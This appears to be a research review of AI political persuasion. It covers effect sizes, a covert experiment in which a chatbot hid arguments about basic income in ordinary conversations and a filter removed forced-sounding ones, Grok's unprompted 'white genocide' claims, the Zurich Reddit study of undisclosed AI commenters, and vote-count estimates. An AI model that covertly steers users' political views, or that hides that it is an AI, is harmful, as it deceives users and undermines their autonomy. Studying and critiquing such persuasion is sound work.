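### Could this literature be inflated like the nudge literature?

Selective publication of significant results inflated published nudge effects, but it should matter much less here because the main chatbot experiments are large and their effects are far from zero. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment on college tuition, the standard error was 0.9 percentage points, so any estimate above about 1.8 points would have been significant. The measured effect was 20.3 points, and selective publication can't make a 2-point effect look like a 20-point one at that sample size.

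Preregistration offers further protection, and researchers have published some disappointing results, including those on tailored messages and interactive exchanges. The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment also raised support on a different issue by 21 percentage points, close to the 20.3 points for college tuition, although Kalla worked on both studies.

Two meta-analyses compare AI with human persuaders, but neither shows how AI compares with no message. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found an average difference of 0.02 SD between AI and humans, which was not significant. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes an earlier and much larger meta-analysis of 121 experiments, in which AI and humans did equally well at changing attitudes and behavior. AI and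 humans could both have large effects and still show no difference in these comparisons.

Hölbling and colleagues, whose search ended in May 2025, found only seven eligible studies. These provided 12 estimates from 17,422 participants, fewer people than Chen, Kalla and Le recruited alone. Five of the estimates used models from the GPT-3 generation, and seven tested single messages instead of conversations. Results varied widely between studies. One test suggested publication bias (p = 0.018), while trim and fill added no missing studies. Twelve estimates are too few for either test to be conclusive. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because journals might be interested both in chatbots that are more persuasive than humans and in ones that are less persuasive.

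Inflated estimates are more likely to come from conditions the experiments share. Researchers often recruited from the same pool of paid survey workers. In the contest between humans and AI, about 4,000 people had 16,000 conversations. Some topics also favored persuasion. The debaters picked issues they expected to argue well, and Velez and colleagues picked universal basic income partly because few Americans had firm views on it. The largest study covered 707 issues, which partly guards against this.

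Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because some effects on opinion lasted ten months and participants were willing to give away real money. But the researchers paid every participant to take part, and larger samples and preregistration can't correct for that.

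## How much does AI persuade in ordinary use?

Researchers paid people to have almost all the persuasive conversations described in the previous section. Someone who opens a chatbot at home chooses the subject, and usually wants help with homework or a business plan. A company that wanted to shift its users' politics would have to wait for a suitable subject to come up or have the chatbot raise one uninvited. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok inserted unprompted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the episode quickly made the news. Velez and colleagues designed their eight-week experiment to measure what a subtler attempt could achieve.

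### A working chatbot with a hidden instruction

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot could search the web, read uploaded files and hold spoken conversations, and users could choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For about four weeks everyone used an unmodified version and earned money for tasks such as planning a trip. During that time, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

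The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

| Group | People | Chatbot for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of universal basic income when an opening arose | Unrelated subject |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated subject |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Chatbot argued against the user's view of basic income |

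All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. In the covert group, the model had hidden instructions to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. In those conversations, it was to mention basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation and only if there was a natural opening. Another model checked whether each insertion sounded forced, and if a closing paragraph did, the system deleted it before the user saw it.

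Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the 0.36 SD from the single open conversation. Support for a $1,500 monthly payment shifted by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after the open conversation. The researchers also asked one basic-income question every week. They could not distinguish the covert effect from zero in any of the seven weekly surveys, and it did not clearly grow over time.

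On a five-point scale, the covert effect on policy opinions was about as large as the effect of presidential advertisements on candidate ratings in experiments by Coppock and colleagues, although these are different outcomes.

### The subject rarely came up

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter at least one mention of basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the subject at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

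The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, or a little over two conversations per person in eight weeks. The researchers trained a classifier to spot messages that could plausibly lead to basic income, and even in conversations with such a message, the chatbot mentioned the subject only 11% of the time.

Basic income was a favorable choice of subject because related topics came up more often than some other political issues. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Abortion appeared in 0.04%, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. A chatbot instructed to argue about abortion under the same rules would have had almost no relevant conversations in which to do so.

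The side the chatbot argued also mattered. It could work an argument for basic income into a conversation more easily than an argument against it, and the subject came up in an average of 3.0 conversations per user when it argued in favor and 1.8 when it argued against. The effect was also larger when the chatbot argued opponents toward basic income (0.057 SD) than when it argued supporters away from it (0.022 SD), though the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

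### The arguments that arrived did little

Rarity alone doesn't explain the small result. If it did, the effect among people who encountered an argument should have been about as large as in the open conversation, but it was only 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD. This calculation uses the 51-point rise in exposure, which is smaller than the 60% who encountered any mention because some mentions hedged instead of arguing the assigned side.

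Roughly half the group received no argument, which accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of about five reflects how little the arguments moved the people who received them.

One reason is that the covert conversations contained less about basic income, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open ones.

Fading over time probably contributed as well. About a quarter of the people who answered the final survey had held a conversation with an opening for basic income in the previous 24 hours. In that group, the intention-to-treat effect was 0.099 SD and the effect among the exposed was 0.14 SD, two fifths of the open conversation's effect. When the researchers widened the window to seven days, the two figures fell to 0.059 and 0.087 SD. Decay would produce this pattern, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect before it had time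 to fade. But people who discuss money the day before a survey are not a random group, so the figures are only suggestive.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether a company could increase the effect through repetition. They took each person's conversations from before the experiment, replayed them under the covert instruction and counted how often the chatbot would have raised basic income. The third of users with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views did not change any more than the other group's. A one-SD increase in predicted openings changed the effect by −0.003 SD.

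The uncertainty range for that estimate is −0.045 to 0.038, and the upper end is as large as the whole covert effect. The test found no sign that more exposure helps, but it can't rule out that possibility. The two groups also differed by only about one conversation, so the result has little bearing on what dozens of conversations would do.

The hidden instruction's wording and the models do not seem to be the problem. In the social-media test from the previous section, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to stress its benefits for mental health. Compared with a chatbot instructed to give a balanced account, it had an initial effect of 0.17 SD, which faded to between 0.06 and 0.08 SD five to eight weeks later and to 0.03 SD after nine weeks. Covert persuasion therefore worked much better when the user had come to talk about the subject.

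Another preliminary test suggests that the type of participant matters. Among 1,000 people from a paid survey platform, one open conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. In the main experiment, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD among registered voters who had used the chatbot for three months. The tests may differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason to be careful with results from survey platforms, even when exposure is guaranteed.

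### What users noticed

People in the covert group were more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.120 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it and to recommend it to a friend, by 0.113 SD each. In SDs, the hidden instruction's effect on users' willingness to recommend the chatbot was about three times as large as its effect on their views on basic income.

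These results were barely statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The covert group also trusted the chatbot about as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages, though a weekly payment gave all participants a reason to keep taking part. In a market where users can switch to another chatbot for free, a slightly lower willingness to continue could hurt a company more.

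People rated the open conversation 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat on how much it was trying to persuade them, about twelve times the figure for covert persuasion. Its effect on opinion was about ten times as large. By this rough comparison, hiding the persuasion made it less noticeable and less effective by similar proportions.

A more aggressive instruction would probably have annoyed people more. The researchers took 437 real opening messages from the covert group and generated a reply to each under the open instruction. A model trained to predict which answers people like scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher. It scored the covert reply higher in 80% of the pairs where the open reply brought up basic income.

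Outsiders could also detect such a campaign. Covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so auditors who regularly send the same questions can see when the answers become more political. A company would have more chances to persuade users if it steered them broadly left or right than if it pushed a single issue, but it would have to change answers on many subjects, which would give auditors more to find.

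### Could a determined company do better?

Persuasion was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to use the chatbot and added features that encouraged conversations about the economy. The topic, basic income, probably helped too. Politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so few Americans take their view of it from their party. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarized issue or in a prominent election.

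Other features of the study probably made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not give the models the kind of persuasion training that helped small open models in the 707-issue study. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the arguments began and had signed a consent form that mentioned persuasive information. People who already trusted the chatbot moved more than people who did not (0.060 against 0.021 SD). That difference could easily be chance, but if it is real, a chatbot someone has relied on for years might be more persuasive.

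A company or a campaign could also influence what a chatbot reads by filling the web with slanted pages. The company or campaign would not need access to the hidden instruction or have to wait for the chatbot to raise the subject. The experiment did not test this method.

The sample may also have been harder to persuade than the public. It was more Democratic than the voter rolls it came from and more politically engaged, with 83% having voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in the three states. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, so the participants were unusual in ways the voter file does not record.

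Together, the limits don't clearly make the estimate of 0.034 SD too high or too low. It fits one situation fairly well, in which a company adds a cautious instruction to an ordinary chatbot and changes nothing else.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

A chatbot has the best chance to persuade when users raise politics themselves. Most of the public data on how often they do comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used data Anthropic had released for April and May.

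| Type of US conversation with Claude | Period in 2026 | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about politics and public records | April and May | About 0.5% |
| Touches on politics, public policy or social issues | Late September | 5.75% |
| About elections or voting | Late September | 0.51% |
| Asks whom or what to vote for | Late September | 0.01% |
| Touches on politics | Election Day | About 10% |
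| About elections or voting | Election Day | More than 5% |

Politics takes up half a percent of conversations if a conversation has to be mainly about politics to count, and nearly 6% if it only has to touch on it. On the covert-persuasion platform, the researchers looked for candidates' names and election vocabulary and found that 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

People talk to AI about politics more as an election approaches. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the political share of conversations by about 20%. The rise before the general election was much steeper, with the share of conversations about elections or voting about ten times as high on Election Day as in late September. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity stayed below 0.5% of use for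 most of that year and reached just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Those figures cover all of the company's products, including the ones that businesses build on, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

The covert experiment ended on October 1, before most of this increase. Timing matters because much of a September conversation's persuasive effect may fade before the user votes, while the effect of an Election Day conversation has almost no time to fade.

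Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood on an issue. In April and May, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests that receive little coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic options in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate the voter was considering.

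Zaller's model implies that the people who raise politics with a chatbot may be the hardest to persuade. That is plausible for a presidential race, but less so for a voter who photographs a ballot full of unfamiliar judges. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact moves far more votes in ballot measures than in general elections. Political conversations with chatbots may therefore be rare but still happen where people are easiest to influence. However, nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade in these cases, and its ordinary answers may push different voters in different directions.

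A small share of conversations can also involve many people. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). If each user had 50 conversations a month, a number made up for illustration, a 0.51% share would mean about one election conversation a month for every four users. Most of those conversations would probably come from a minority of users, and Claude's users may not resemble those of other chatbots. Americans most often ask Claude for help with business tasks and homework.

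### Persuading people who ask for an argument

An experiment on Reddit gave a much more alarming result. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to comment in r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to any reply that leads them to reconsider or modify it. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers analyzed the 478 posts that had not been deleted.

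The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. For every reply, the system wrote 16 drafts, and another model chose the winner in a knockout tournament.

| Author of the comment | Information available to the AI | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | The post | 17% |
| AI, personalized | The post and the poster's inferred personal traits | 18% |
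| AI, trained on the forum's style | The post, after training on past winning comments | 9% |
| Human users | Not applicable | 3% |

The generic and personalized versions outperformed about 98% of the forum's regular commenters. Knowing the poster's traits made almost no difference, consistent with the experiments on tailored messages in the previous section.

The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison between versions of the AI, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to a human or an AI reply. They also excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The human figure is an average over every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones. The AI posted only the best of its 16 drafts, after a researcher had read it. Differences in speed do not seem to explain the result, which held after the researchers adjusted for how soon each comment appeared.

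The analysis excluded more than half of the posts because they had been deleted. The delta rates are too high if people who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, and too low if they were more likely to.

The Reddit audience was unusual. In the basic-income experiment, there were few openings for persuasion and the user's attention was elsewhere. On this forum, everyone who posts is inviting counterarguments, has set aside time to read them, and knows that the forum values changing one's mind. The Reddit result is therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot gets a chance to persuade, and better evidence of how well it persuades someone who is looking for a good counterargument.

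A delta is also hard to compare with a shift in SDs or percentage points, because a poster may award one for a new consideration and keep most of the original opinion. Nobody asked the posters for their views a month later. But posters gave their deltas in public and without payment, so a wish to please researchers can't explain them. The count also excludes people who read the comments without replying. If the three versions handled similar numbers of posts, the AI accounts earned about 70 deltas on the analyzed posts in four months.

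The ethical objections are serious. The posters never agreed to take part, and they had no way to know that an AI was writing to them. For the personalized version, a model inferred each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers planned to tell the community only after it ended. The forum's moderators objected when they learned of the study.

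The secrecy also adds to the evidence's value, because people who do not know about an experiment can't adjust their behavior to it. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which is fairer but may have made them more guarded. Researchers are unlikely to repeat the Reddit design, so direct evidence about undisclosed AI persuasion in public forums will probably remain scarce.

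The result does show that undisclosed AI comments can pass unnoticed. In four months, no forum user suggested that an AI had written them. Users of the covert chatbot, however, knew they were talking to a machine and noticed a slant.

### Campaign texts written by AI

Election campaigns can start conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and in 2026 some campaigns used AI to answer the replies. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reported that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. They work from campaign-approved material, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change voters' minds.

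The best-documented case came in April 2026, before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The message introduced a "virtual assistant" and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Just over 10,000 people, about 0.9%, replied.

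Chen and colleagues advertised a persuasive chatbot on Meta's platforms and got almost exactly the same participation rate as the Wisconsin texts. Only the ads offered payment, a dollar for taking part, and the two studies counted participation differently. Both rates suggest that about one person in a hundred accepts an unsolicited invitation to talk politics with a chatbot.

Taylor won by a large margin. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* quotes a founder of Convos, the company that built the assistant, on the product's value to voters and campaigns, and says the technology was used to help Taylor across the finish line. The published figures count messages and replies but don't include a comparison group of similar voters who received no text, so they can't show whether the assistant changed any votes. Even if every reply had produced a new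 vote for Taylor, the conversations would have changed the votes of fewer than one in a hundred people on the list.

The text itself might also have influenced some of the 99% who didn't reply. Ordinary campaign texts, with no AI behind them, have small measurable effects. Northeastern University summarizes a field experiment from the 2018 midterms in which texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. A fair test of AI texting would therefore randomly assign voters to receive nothing, an ordinary text, or a text that lets them talk to an AI. The difference between the last two groups would be the AI's contribution.

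NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes disagreement in the political texting industry about how large that difference would be. Some predict that AI will transform campaigning because it can answer each voter's questions and collect data on their concerns. Others consider campaign texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. The low reply rate in Wisconsin supports the doubters on persuasion. It matters less to a campaign that mainly wants to learn what worries voters, since 10,000 conversations would be a very large set of interviews, though only with people who answer political texts.

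## How are experiments turned into vote counts?

Researchers can rarely observe how many votes a technology has changed, so they usually calculate the number from an experiment. Before chatbots, the best-known calculation of this kind was about search engines. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on what happens when a search engine ranks pages favoring one candidate above pages favoring a rival. Epstein later reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

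The order of search results could matter because people seldom look far down the list. One analysis of about 300 million clicks, which Epstein and Robertson cite, found that 91.5% went to the first page of results and 32.5% to the first result.

For each of the first three experiments, the researchers recruited 102 eligible voters in the San Diego area and paid them $25 each. They wanted people with no settled preference, so they asked about an election most Americans knew nothing about, the 2010 contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott for prime minister of Australia. Participants read short biographies, said how they would vote, and then spent up to 15 minutes researching the candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages that favored Gillard first, another saw the pages that favored Abbott first, and a control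 group saw the two kinds alternate. All participants then said again how they would vote.

The fourth experiment repeated this online with a larger American sample. The fifth recruited 2,150 voters in India shortly before they voted in the 2014 national election. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups, usually without people noticing.

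### What the 20% measures

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig worked back through the raw counts. In the first experiment, one group saw search rankings biased toward Gillard and another saw rankings biased toward Abbott. In one of these groups, 8 of the 34 people preferred the favored candidate before searching, and 22 did afterward. In the other, the number rose from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson added the two groups together, so that support for the favored candidate rose from 31 to 46, and called the increase, 15 / 31 = 48%, the vote manipulation power (VMP). But the favored candidates had a net gain of only 15 of the 68 people in the two groups, or 22%.

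To apply the result to an election, they used this formula:

**largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn = share of voters with internet access × share of those who are undecided × VMP**

Zweig objects that the VMP combines the shifts toward both candidates, although a real manipulator would favor only one. Zweig is right about the number of people, but the objection matters less for the margin. Suppose 100 undecided voters split 50–50, and biased rankings change the split to 60–40. Only 10 people changed their minds, but the margin is 20 points because each of them took a vote from one side and gave it to the other. The VMP is also 20% (10 / 50). Addady (2015), in *Researchers claim that Google could 'rig the 2016 election'*, reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' opinions by 20%, which most readers would take to mean one voter in five.

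The formula also gives the wrong margin when there are three candidates, as in India. The favored candidates started with 728 supporters and gained 77, so the VMP was 10.6%, but those 77 were only 3.6% of the participants. Zweig puts the shift at between 2% and 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate, and shows with invented numbers that the VMP in a three-way race can exceed 100%.

Epstein and Robertson got the headline figure of 20% by removing the people who had turned away from the favored candidate, which raised the VMP to 19.8%. They reasoned that a search engine could learn to recognize such people and would not show them biased results. The often-quoted 80% came from one demographic subgroup among many. Anyone who compares enough small groups will find one with a very large shift by chance.

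The Indian participants, who knew the candidates and were about to vote, shifted their preferences much less than Americans choosing between two unfamiliar Australian candidates. Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern in campaign experiments.

### From a laboratory to a national election

The formula includes internet access and the number of undecided voters, but not how many undecided voters look up the candidates. It also assumes that a real search engine would rank pages as lopsidedly as Kadoodle did, that the shift lasts until people vote, and that no other influence offsets it. In a country where 80% of voters have internet access, 10% of those are undecided, and the VMP is 20%, the formula gives a margin of 1.6 percentage points. If only a quarter of the undecided voters look up the candidates, and half the effect lasts until election day, the margin falls to 0.2 points.

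Epstein and Robertson argue that conservative and liberal television channels compete for viewers, but one company controls search in most countries, so a candidate ranked unfavorably has no way to compensate. This is a fair point about search results, but the candidate can still advertise, canvass and appear on the news, and voters in the experiments had none of these other sources of information.

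Epstein later made much larger claims. In an essay for ProMarket, he argued that Google had probably been deciding more than 25% of the world's national elections for several years. In his Senate testimony, he said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016, and that without monitoring it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. The upper figure is about a sixth of all votes cast that year. The 2015 formula estimated what a search engine could do if it tried. Claiming that Google moved 2.6 million votes also requires evidence that its rankings favored Clinton, that undecided voters saw them, and that they voted differently as a result.

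Epstein has tried to collect some of that evidence by recording what search engines and other platforms show to real people. In 2022 his team monitored the computers of 2,742 voters in ten swing states, and by late 2023 the panel had grown to more than 13,000 voters in all 50 states. These recordings could measure exposure, which most forecasts have to guess, but they can't show how those voters would have voted if they had seen different results.

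The laboratory effect is probably real. Epstein and Li's *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024) reports a close replication and lists more than a dozen other studies that fully or partly reproduced the effect. The original experiments could also understate it in one respect, since each participant searched in only one session while voters search for months. Whether the effects of repeated exposure add up is as uncertain here as it is for partisan news.

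Epstein and Robertson's paper cites a sounder way to estimate votes. In 2007, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared places that had gained access to Fox News with places that had not. Conservative votes rose where the channel arrived, by enough to account for 10,757 votes in Florida in 2000, where the Republican candidate won by 537. Because this estimate is based on actual votes, it already reflects who watched, how long the effect lasted and how rivals responded.

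### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues included the step that Epstein and Robertson left out. They asked what it costs to get a person's attention as well as how far a message moves that person, and compared chatbots with video advertisements on this basis:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure ÷ (effect in the survey × deflator)**

They used the same survey effect for both, 5 percentage points, because a chatbot and a video of a teacher had persuaded people about equally well five weeks after the experiment. They then paid to recruit people for chatbot conversations in different ways and estimated the price of advertising from market data:

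| Method | Cost of one exposure | Deflator | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Chatbot, participants from the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |

The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026) gives the published range as $48 to $75 for chatbots, with traditional methods still at $100.

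A "persuaded voter" here is someone who now supports a policy, mainly in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Chen and colleagues sometimes call this a vote, but nobody measured votes, and a person who changes position on one issue may well still vote for the same candidate. The 5-point effect is also rounded. According to the paper's appendix, the chatbot's effect after five weeks was 6.9 points on the tuition question and 5.4 and 3.6 points on two related questions. Using 6.9 would cut every cost in the table by about a quarter without changing their order.

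People on Meta also wrote less to the chatbot than survey participants did. When the advertisement offered a dollar, 248 people opened the survey, but 59% of them wrote nothing to the chatbot, so the typical conversation contained only the chatbot's opening line, which made no argument. The cost in the table is based on the 102 people who wrote at least one message. Counting only the 73 who wrote at least two raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73. The model assumes that all of these people shifted as much as survey participants, who typically wrote four or five messages.

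### How many voters each method could reach

Chen and colleagues also estimated the most people that each method could persuade:

| Method | People reached | Share who take part | Effect after the deflator | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 110,000 | 100% | 5 pp | 5,500 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 130 million | 0.9% | 5 pp | 57,000 |
| One month of YouTube advertising | 42 million | 100% | 0.05 pp | 21,000 |

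Prolific is cheap, but its active American users make up a tiny part of the electorate. The Meta figure assumes that a campaign could show the advertisement to half of American adults and that they would respond as the first 8,253 did. Chen and colleagues think even that may be too optimistic because a university ran their advertisement, and people respond more to universities than to most other organizations.

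They concluded that conventional advertising is much easier to scale, but their totals don't clearly show this. The Meta campaign persuades more people than the month of YouTube, but it also reaches about three times as many, and the two methods persuade almost the same share of the people they reach. Advertising appears so weak only because the model discards 99% of its effect.

### Changing the deflators

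The researchers told 12 experts about a video that had moved opinion by 16 points immediately after viewing, and asked what share of that effect a non-skippable YouTube advertisement would have one day later. The median answer, or deflator for advertisements, was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%.

Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, arguing that real campaigns often persuade almost nobody and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They used no deflator for the chatbot and did not ask the experts for one. Both choices make chatbots look more effective relative to advertising, which is reasonable in what the researchers describe as a bounding exercise. Even with every assumption tilted toward chatbots, the cost advantage is only about twofold. It is misleading to quote $48 against $100 as a best estimate without the assumptions behind it.

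The results below apply different deflators to Chen and colleagues' other figures. Apart from the first row, none of these estimates comes from the paper:

| Deflator for advertisements | Deflator for chatbots | Advertisements, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbots, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–$74 |
| 1% | 14% | $100 | $341–$526 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $341–$526 |
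| 14% | 50% | $7 | $96–$147 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–$74 |
| 60% | 100% | $2 | $48–$74 |

Using the experts' median for both methods reverses the ranking and makes advertisements about 50 to 75 times cheaper. A conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a view, so if both methods have the same survey effect, chatbots are cheaper only if they keep at least 48 to 74 times as much of that effect in real use. Chen and colleagues' deflators differ by a factor of 100, which is above that threshold. Even if a chatbot loses none of its effect outside the survey, advertisements are cheaper if they keep more than about 2% of theirs.

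The comparison also depends on the price of advertising. According to Google's data, non-skippable YouTube advertisements cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, but practitioners estimated $50 based on the 2024 election, when campaigns were competing for space. Chen and colleagues used the higher price. At Google's prices, advertisements would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even with a 1% deflator, which is less than any of the chatbot estimates.

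Newer models have made the assumption that chatbots and advertisements are equally persuasive out of date. In Chen, Kalla and Le's August 2025 experiment, chatbots were 1.5 times as persuasive as a short advocacy video. If that ratio held five weeks later, advertisements would need to keep about 3% of their effect, instead of 2%, to come out ahead.

Still, $7 is not a credible price for a vote. At that price, $1 million would buy about 140,000 supporters, and any well-funded campaign could win almost any statewide race. With a 14% deflator, one view of a YouTube advertisement would move opinion by 0.7 points five weeks later. Coppock and colleagues measured a shift of the same size in intended votes immediately after people watched presidential advertisements in a survey, where they had to pay attention. A 14% deflator may be reasonable for a little-discussed policy, but in a general election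 it could be closer to 1%.

### Whether the two deflators should differ

Chatbots probably keep more of their survey effect than advertisements do. An advertiser pays for a view even when the viewer looks at a phone or leaves the room. Chen and colleagues count a chatbot conversation only if the person wrote something, so their cost per conversation already includes the cost of reaching people who ignored the invitation. Applying the advertisement deflator to chatbots would therefore count inattention twice. The experts gave their 14% figure for non-skippable videos, so the $341 to $526 range is probably too high.

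But 100% is too generous. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who arrived through Meta. Someone who answers a political advertisement out of curiosity, or for a dollar, can leave after a sentence, whereas people in a paid survey have a reason to finish. The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment moved registered voters about half as far as a similar one had moved people on a paid survey platform. With a deflator of 50%, chatbots would cost $96 to $147 per persuaded voter.

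That range includes the $100 that Chen and colleagues estimate for advertisements, so their data are compatible with chatbots being somewhat cheaper than advertising, about as expensive, or dozens of times more expensive. The result depends mostly on two numbers, one of which was guessed by 12 people and the other not estimated at all.

The calculation also counts the first day of fading twice for advertisements. The experts estimated the effect one day after viewing, so their answers already allowed for that day's fading. Chen and colleagues then multiplied those answers by the share of the effect that remained after five weeks. This makes advertisements look slightly too expensive.

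### Why exposure usually decides the total

Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* explains why such calculations depend so heavily on audience size. They multiply exposure by persuasiveness, so a 10% error in either changes the total by 10%. But exposure varies far more in practice, so ordinary content with a huge audience usually has a greater total effect than very persuasive content with an ordinary audience.

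For example, if a chatbot is three times as persuasive as a typical advertisement and 100,000 people talk to it, it has the same total effect as an advertisement with 300,000 attentive viewers. An advertisement that reaches 10 million people has about 33 times the chatbot's total effect.

The chatbot experiments fit this argument. On the tuition policy, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of four companies' models at 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the least at 18.8, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio between chatbots and the advocate's video was only 1.5. By contrast, 113 times as many people saw Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement (8,253) as wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

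Forecasts that count only the cost of producing messages leave out this larger factor. An article from Knight-Hennessy Scholars, a program at Stanford University, estimated that anyone could generate personalized conversational messages for every registered American voter for less than $1 million, and could now target the 80,000 swing voters who decided the 2016 election for under $3,000. The second figure is less than four cents a voter, which is plausible for the computing alone. Chen and colleagues put that cost at about five cents a conversation, or 1% to 2% of what they paid in total.

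The rest of the money was spent on getting people to talk. The 80,000 figure is roughly Donald Trump's combined margin in the three closest states that decided the election, so it doesn't describe specific people a campaign could find and contact. Even if a campaign could identify them, only about 720 would have a conversation at the 0.9% response rate of Chen and colleagues' paid Meta advertisement. If chatbots optimized for persuasion produced the 25-point shift the article gives, about 180 of the 720 would change their minds, before any fading. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, also says that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them in the first place, which is a high bar.

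The argument about exposure is weaker where the average message does almost nothing. Campaign contact shortly before a general election moved votes by an average of 0.13 points. The Oregon abortion-rights mailing moved them by about 4 points, roughly thirty times as much, although the Oregon campaign achieved this by choosing its audience in advance. In a small electorate, such as a town voting on a ballot measure, a campaign may be able to reach nearly everybody. Exposure can't grow much further after that, so what the message says matters more.

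Exposure and persuasiveness are also linked. A non-skippable advertisement reaches many people because they don't have to do anything to see it, while a conversation may persuade more partly because only interested people start one. A forecast that multiplies the advertisement's reach by the conversation's effect therefore doesn't describe any existing product.

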